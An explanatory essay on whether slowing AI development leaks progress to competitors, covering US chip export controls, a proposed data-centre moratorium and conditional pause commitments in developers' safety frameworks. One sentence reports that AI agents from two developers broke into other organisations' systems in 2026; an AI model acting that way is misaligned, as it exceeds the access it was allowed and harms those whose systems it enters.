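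US export controls bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, which leaves those chips for other buyers. In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies forecast that new US rules on rented computing might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rules wouldn't affect revenue because the company had such a large backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had good reason to reassure investors, because the previous chief executive had resigned a week earlier. But if she was right, other customers will take nearly all the chips that China can't have, and American companies will probably take most of them, as they are the largest buyers.

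Suppose, for illustration, that the world buys 100 units of advanced chips a year, with 60 going to American buyers, 25 to buyers in other permitted countries and 15 to buyers in one restricted country. As in the main example of the take-up formula, the elasticity of supply is 0.5 and the elasticity of demand is 1. If controls stop all sales to the restricted country, American buyers gain about 6.7 units, buyers in the other permitted countries gain about 2.8, and sellers produce about 5.6 fewer units.

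The restricted country has lost 15 units, but the world total has fallen by little more than a third of that. An estimate of how much export controls slow AI overall should therefore subtract the extra chips that speed up everyone else from the restricted country's loss. In a shortage, when sellers can barely change supply, the net reduction would be almost zero.

Some members of Congress wanted the Gain AI Act to give American companies priority over Chinese buyers for the chips, but Nvidia led a successful effort in 2025 to keep the act out of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The licence terms of January 2026 include a weaker version, which bars chip exports to China from reducing the production capacity available to American customers.

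Chips denied to one country aren't always sold elsewhere quickly, though. In autumn 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is up to three times as many chips as Colossus 1 contains. The H200 is an older model, so American developers who want Nvidia's newest chips may not be eager to buy it.

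### Export controls when the United States slows down

Suppose American buyers in the same illustrative market now cut their purchases by 20 units a year. The table compares the results with and without controls on the restricted country.

| Where the 20 units go | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers in other permitted countries | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Buyers in the restricted country | 3.3 | 0 |
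| Sellers never make them | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| Share taken up abroad | 44% | 37% |

The controls keep every released chip out of the restricted country, but total take-up abroad falls by only seven percentage points because buyers in permitted countries face less competition and get more chips. If supply is very inflexible, with an elasticity of 0.1, take-up abroad is 80% without controls and 75% with them, so the controls mainly change which foreign buyers get the chips.

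That may be enough for a government whose main worry is one rival. It also matters for frontier progress, because countries differ in how they use chips. If the restricted country put half of its extra chips into frontier research but permitted countries put in only a quarter of theirs, frontier input leakage would be 15% without controls and 9% with them.

Countries allowed to buy the extra chips could adopt the same slowdown and refuse them, in the kind of club that Lancieri describes. Foreign buyers would then take almost none of the chips, apart from those smuggled. Without such an agreement, some of the "foreign" buyers might be American companies building in Britain or Japan to escape the limit at home.

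The licence terms of January 2026 accidentally link Chinese purchases to American ones. Chip shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States, so if Americans bought a third less, the ceiling would also fall by a third. The condition about American supply would have the opposite effect, because exporters could meet it more easily if Americans wanted fewer chips. Neither condition mattered much in late 2026, since Beijing was letting in far fewer chips than Washington had approved.

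### What Chinese developers can still get

Chinese developers have four main ways to get computing power despite the controls. They can buy older American chips under licence, rent chips abroad, obtain smuggled chips or use Chinese chips.

Licensed sales have been much smaller than the licences allow. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, while its more advanced Blackwell chips remained banned. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

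Small batches of H200s arrived in the summer. In *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, Goel reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, and that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their purchases outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Companies could use the chips in Hong Kong, but it has little spare power or data-centre space. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why or for how long.

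At the start of December 2026, an American slowdown would not have sent large numbers of licensed chips to China, because the American and Chinese governments and Nvidia would have prevented it. This could change quickly, because Beijing has already loosened its limits once to help Chinese developers train better models.

A rule in force since November 19 has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in third countries. It requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra, so a site below the threshold would be far too small for a similar run.

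A Chinese developer might still rent 750 chips at each of 20 separate sites, or 15,000 in all. It could use them to serve customers or run many small experiments. Combining them for one large training run would be harder technically, and also legally, because data centres that share work over a network count as one under the rule. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users.

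The rule would matter during an American slowdown because it covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia lost its American tenant and wanted to rent the machines to a Chinese developer, it would need authorisation for the change of use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. However, the licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to stop a data centre in Texas from renting idle chips to a Chinese customer over the internet. This gap would matter much more if a slowdown left many American chips idle.

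Smugglers supply an unknown number of chips to China. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. This range is too wide to help much in calculating leakage. More recently, Nvidia's banned B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. On November 23 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping China get restricted chips, and to six other companies in Southeast Asia.

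In the illustrative market, even modest evasion would undo much of what the controls achieve. If developers from the restricted country rented or smuggled a fifth of the 7.4 units that permitted countries gained, they would get 1.5 units, nearly half of what they would have gained from the American slowdown without controls.

An export ban doesn't cover chips that China makes itself. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Chip counts can be misleading, since one Nvidia H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20 that Nvidia previously sold in China. Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips to serve customers, but most still depend on Nvidia for training.

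In the *Townhall* column, a former congressman argues that export controls encourage China to build its own chips. He voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. Huawei's growth fits this argument, but Beijing's limits on imported chips and rapidly growing demand for AI would also have increased the company's sales.

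The objection is strongest over long periods. In the illustrative market, the restricted country would have had 18.3 units of imported chips during the American slowdown without controls. The controls would therefore have to prompt more than 18.3 units of extra domestic production to leave it better off. That seems implausible within a year, but much less implausible within ten.

Congress was close to tightening the rules further in early December. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent and say it would also cover remote access, while Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says it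 would last at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is meant to counter smuggling by making it possible to tell which country a chip has gone to. The Match Act would restrict the equipment China needs to make its own chips and press allied suppliers to do the same.

### A moratorium joined to an export ban

None of these rules would slow American developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would halt data-centre construction in the United States and stop the chips from going to countries that continue building.

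Section 3 of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop all work to build or upgrade AI data centres. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers, and prevent data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

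Section 4 of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), this would "stop a global race". More than 100 American communities have already halted data centres locally, but developers can still build in the next county. A national moratorium would remove that option, and the export ban would make building abroad much harder.

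The existing controls single out China and some other countries, but the bill's ban would also cover Britain, Japan and every other ally that lacked comparable laws. Few countries would be likely to qualify at first, because even the United States wouldn't have such laws when the moratorium began. In the illustrative market, permitted countries would therefore lose both their 7.4 extra units and the chips they had been buying before. Sellers would have almost no lawful buyers for new AI chips.

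Such a ban might be hard to enforce. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and they would need to cooperate or face American penalties. The existing controls cover many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology, and the Commerce Department would presumably try the same approach. The satellite argument would also be stronger than it is today, because allies that could no longer buy any American chips would have a strong reason to develop their own or buy from Huawei.

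The bill would not stop frontier research in the United States either. Laboratories could keep training models in existing data centres, but they couldn't upgrade those centres. Their stock of chips would stop growing, which would gradually slow them down, though they could still improve their algorithms. The bill also would not stop researchers from moving abroad or existing data centres from renting capacity to foreign developers.

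The bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers had little chance of passing in 2026. Most lawmakers of both parties had rejected a moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Sanders introduced the bill in March, and the House version went to committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both versions will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless they pass first. Senator Hawley, a prominent Republican, called for a national moratorium after his party's losses in the November elections, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

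Opponents of a moratorium mostly argue that the United States would lose its lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed. The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls the proposal unilateral disarmament and argues that it would let other countries surpass American companies. Losing a lead isn't in itself leakage, whether for a country or a single company. An export ban could delay the loss by denying China new American chips, but a long enough moratorium would still let China overtake the United States.

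## Whether leakage is a reason not to slow down alone

Companies, like countries, cite competition as a reason to keep going. The argument against slowing down alone is that competitors will continue, take the talent, compute and market share that the slowing developer gives up, and be less careful, while the developer that falls behind loses influence over later decisions. If all of this is true, slowing down alone does little good and may do harm.

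Anthropic made much of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer study safety effectively. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February it dropped its promise to do so regardless of what competitors do.

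Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on leakage, because careless developers could take the lead without speeding up if the careful one slowed down. A low leakage rate therefore only partly answers the argument.

### Competitors will continue

Leakage occurs only if competitors speed up, not if they simply continue at the same pace. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". He was probably right that China wouldn't pause in the near future, and Google also kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic held back.

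Other developers might even slow down, because followers would have fewer new results to copy. Some campaigners defend unilateral pauses for this reason, although they would prefer a global agreement. A pause could also change politics, because a company that gave up revenue to slow down would be easier to believe when it warned about AI. People who hear such warnings from an AI company often ask why it is building the technology. This political effect is hard to demonstrate. For example, the White House accord came nine days into OpenAI's September pause, but there is no evidence that the pause caused it.

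Critics of unilateral pauses reply that the gap would still close, leaving a careful developer with less time to spare once AI becomes really dangerous. Both sides can be right, because Gan's main example of catching up implies a leakage rate of −0.5 for a one-year stop, but the leader still loses its six-month lead.

### They will take up what the developer gives up

Leakage is a weak reason not to pause alone for a few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic kept nearly all their staff and chips in 2026, and competitors would have made less progress with any extra chips than the stopped projects did on average. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause had "a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Even a large loss to OpenAI would not show that competitors made more progress, since some of the lost sales may not have gone to anyone else.

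The claim is much more plausible for a slowdown that lasts several years. Competitors could then get chips that the developer never ordered, and investors could move their money to companies that were still growing. A developer can't dismiss this risk just because little leaked to competitors during a short pause.

### They are less careful

Developers can't all be more careful than their competitors, even if each believes it is. In 2026 AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios.

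There is little evidence about how much developers differ in the care they take. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but a published framework doesn't show how well a company protects its models. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, so outsiders probably can't tell either.

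Some differences between developers are still large enough to matter. A developer that sells access to a model can withdraw it later and stop people from removing its safeguards, but one that releases the model's weights can do neither. So the claim may be true of only some competitors, and it matters which ones would gain from the slowdown.

### How dangerous competitors would have to be

Suppose each unit of the slowing developer's progress adds d₁ to the risk of catastrophe, and each unit of its competitors' progress adds d₂. If the developer gives up G units and the leakage rate is L, competitors gain L × G units. The slowdown removes G × d₁ of risk and adds L × G × d₂. It therefore reduces total risk if:

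L < d₁ ÷ d₂

At the 28% leakage rate in the earlier example of three equal laboratories, slowing down would reduce total risk unless competitors' progress were at least about 3.6 times as dangerous per unit as the developer's. If it were twice as dangerous, the slowdown would still remove 44% of the risk that the developer's abandoned progress would have created.

| Leakage rate | How many times as dangerous competitors can be before slowing down stops helping |
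|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 28% | 3.6 |
| 58% | 1.7 |
| 78% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 |

If leakage is zero or negative, slowing down passes this test however dangerous competitors are.

Where several competitors gain, d₂ is an average weighted by how much extra progress each makes. Suppose half the gain goes to a laboratory as careful as the slowing developer and half to one that is six times as dangerous. The average is 3.5, so at a leakage rate of 28% the slowdown barely helps. It would do more good than this if the developer could keep its chips from going to the careless laboratory.

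The developer can also use the pause to make its later work safer. If it gives up 10 units of progress and then makes 90 more, each 5% less dangerous than it would have been, it removes a further 4.5 units' worth of risk. Competitors could then be about 5.2 times as dangerous, instead of 3.6, before the benefit disappeared.

These are illustrations, because nobody has measured either the leakage rate or the danger per unit. For a solo slowdown to be harmful at a low leakage rate, competitors must be several times as dangerous as the developer that slows down, but at a rate near 100%, a slight difference in care is enough.

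### Who gets there first, and what delay costs

The break-even test adds up risk over all progress, but much of the danger could come from the first system able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if the leader builds that system first and 20% if its closest competitor does. If the leader slows down so much that the competitor gets there first, the risk doubles even with no leakage, unless the extra time makes the competitor safer. A pause shorter than the leader's lead avoids this problem, because the leader still builds the system first and has had longer to prepare.

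The test also leaves out the benefits of AI, which matter a great deal to companies that otherwise want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of what AI could do for medicine and poverty. He still delayed Anthropic's next model. Leakage reduces what society loses from a slowdown. If competitors make up most of the lost progress, patients lose few of the new treatments AI would have brought, though the slowing company may lose a lot of money. Someone who expects leakage of nearly 100% can't also claim that a solo slowdown would deprive the world of great benefits.

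A month of delay could reduce risk more if it comes shortly before AI systems become dangerous than if it comes several years earlier. Safety researchers can learn more from a system that resembles the dangerous ones than from a much weaker model, and governments may act faster once they can see a serious problem. But that is also when competitors have the strongest reason to overtake a developer that slows down.

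### Saving a lead and losing influence

Some people who favour slowing down argue that a careful leading laboratory shouldn't do it alone too early, because less careful competitors may then be in front when AI is nearly dangerous. They think the laboratory should keep its lead until that point and then use the lead to slow down, when the extra time is most valuable.

This is a good reason to choose the timing carefully, but a company can always say that the time hasn't come. By autumn 2026, leaders of two top laboratories thought that time was close. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Amodei described the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

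An early pause may also shrink a lead less than it appears to. In Gan's catch-up model, if the follower gets 80% of its progress by copying, a two-month pause cuts a six-month lead to about 4.2 months, and the leader regains half of the loss within about five months of restarting. If the follower doesn't copy at all, the lead falls to four months and stays there. A company that is only weeks ahead of a strong domestic competitor shouldn't count on getting its lead back.

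Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, challenges the idea that countries should give up safety rules to stay ahead. He says this idea assumes that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation considerably, and that the extra speed makes a country safer. He disputes the first assumption by pointing out that the gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads shrink that quickly, governments gain little by removing safeguards to extend them.

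Abiri writes about national regulation, and only part of his criticism applies to a single company's pause. Short-lived leads make racing less worthwhile, but they also give a leader less time to slow down before others catch up. His claim that good rules can help innovation doesn't apply, since a pause in training is meant to slow development.

A company may care about its lead mainly for the influence it brings. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. He encourages this partly by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says the approach works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

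Anthropic's own history suggests that a company can have influence without a clear lead. It published the first framework of its kind in 2023, when OpenAI had the best-known model, and those 11 companies followed. GovAI also says that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But we can't tell how many of those companies would have written one anyway, especially once governments took an interest.

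Even a small loss of influence could cancel the benefit of slowing down. Suppose all developers are equally dangerous, one gives up 10 units of progress, and leakage is 28%. The slowdown then removes 7.2 units' worth of risk. If competitors later make 180 units of progress, and each unit is 4% more dangerous because they no longer follow the slowing developer's example, the added risk cancels the whole benefit. If the developer's restraint instead persuades them to make each unit 4% less dangerous, the benefit doubles. A developer that would lose influence by slowing down therefore needs a much lower leakage rate to justify slowing down than one whose restraint others would copy.

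### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer can limit these risks by making its restraint conditional. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case and its own protections are worse.

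Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is when slowing down alone is hardest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, partly fills this gap by stating that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it leaves the decision to the company. Anthropic's two slowdowns later that year show that it doesn't treat competition as a reason never to hold back, although both were short.

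By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if it confirms that a competitor has released a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

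The reasoning resembles the argument from leakage. If people can already get a dangerous capability elsewhere, OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding it. But if every developer had the same rule, each could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the weakest developer's. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the rule may have changed since.

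A conditional promise to slow down causes very little leakage, because the developer gives up nothing until others do the same. But it may achieve nothing if each company waits for the others. Competitors also have to believe the promise, and Anthropic made that harder when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. If a company drops a commitment when competition gets tougher, competitors will reasonably expect it to do so again.

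Companies also need to know whether others have slowed down. On November 30, OpenAI announced that it would publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. If all developers published comparable figures on time, a slowdown would be easier to see. A company could still leave out an unreleased model, so outside evaluators would have to check the figures.

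### Ways of slowing down that leak less

Developers that don't want to wait for others can still choose what to give up. The table compares the main options.

| Way of slowing down | What competitors can gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips and staff | Very little at first | Expensive, and the developer can make up lost time later |
| Keep serving customers with existing models | Customers who want something newer | The revenue can pay for faster research later |
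| Withhold new research methods | What they discover, hire or steal | Useful safety methods may stay secret too |
| Slow down only if others do | Nothing unless someone breaks the promise | The slowdown may never begin |
| Common rule for all developers | Nothing, except for developers outside the rule | Governments have to pass and enforce it |

Keeping chips and staff while serving customers works well for a pause of weeks or months, and is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic did. The developer can then restart quickly, which makes a pause easier to accept but also lets it make up some of the lost time. For the slowdown to have a lasting benefit, the developer should use the time to make its later models safer.

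A developer that withholds its methods can make leakage negative, because competitors have less to learn from. The best policy would be to publish safety research and keep capability research secret, but the two are hard to separate. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

A developer also has to decide whether to announce a pause. A secret pause gives competitors no reason to rush and customers no reason to leave. But other companies can't follow an example they don't know about, and a conditional promise is useless if nobody can check whether the developer kept it. Announcing a short pause after it ends, as OpenAI did in August, avoids some of the commercial risk and still lets others copy the safeguards.

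### A common rule and antitrust law

A common rule removes leakage between the companies it covers, as long as they obey it. Leakage to companies outside the rule also falls as more companies join. With the elasticities from the main example of the take-up formula, outsiders take up 60% of a small cut by a single developer with a quarter of the market, but 33% if developers with three quarters of the market make the cut together.

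Amodei's proposals show that a company may accept much stricter limits when its competitors face them too. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help train its successors. That is about four to six times as long as the 14 days that Anthropic plans to try alone, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants the government to be able to block training if a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

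Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) consider this too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A common rule with no leakage can still be inadequate if it allows AI development to move too fast for safety research to keep up.

Companies could try to agree on a limit themselves, but this could break antitrust law. US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better models could look like an agreement to restrict output. A safety motive may not justify it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Sharing detailed training plans to prove that everyone had slowed down could also be a problem, because competitors could use them to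 coordinate prices or releases.

A company that pauses independently doesn't face this antitrust problem, and neither do companies that obey a limit set by Congress. Agreements on safety tests are probably easier to defend than agreements on how fast to develop models. Companies that want to agree on more than safety tests can submit their plan to the US Justice Department, which has a procedure for telling businesses whether it would expect to challenge one.
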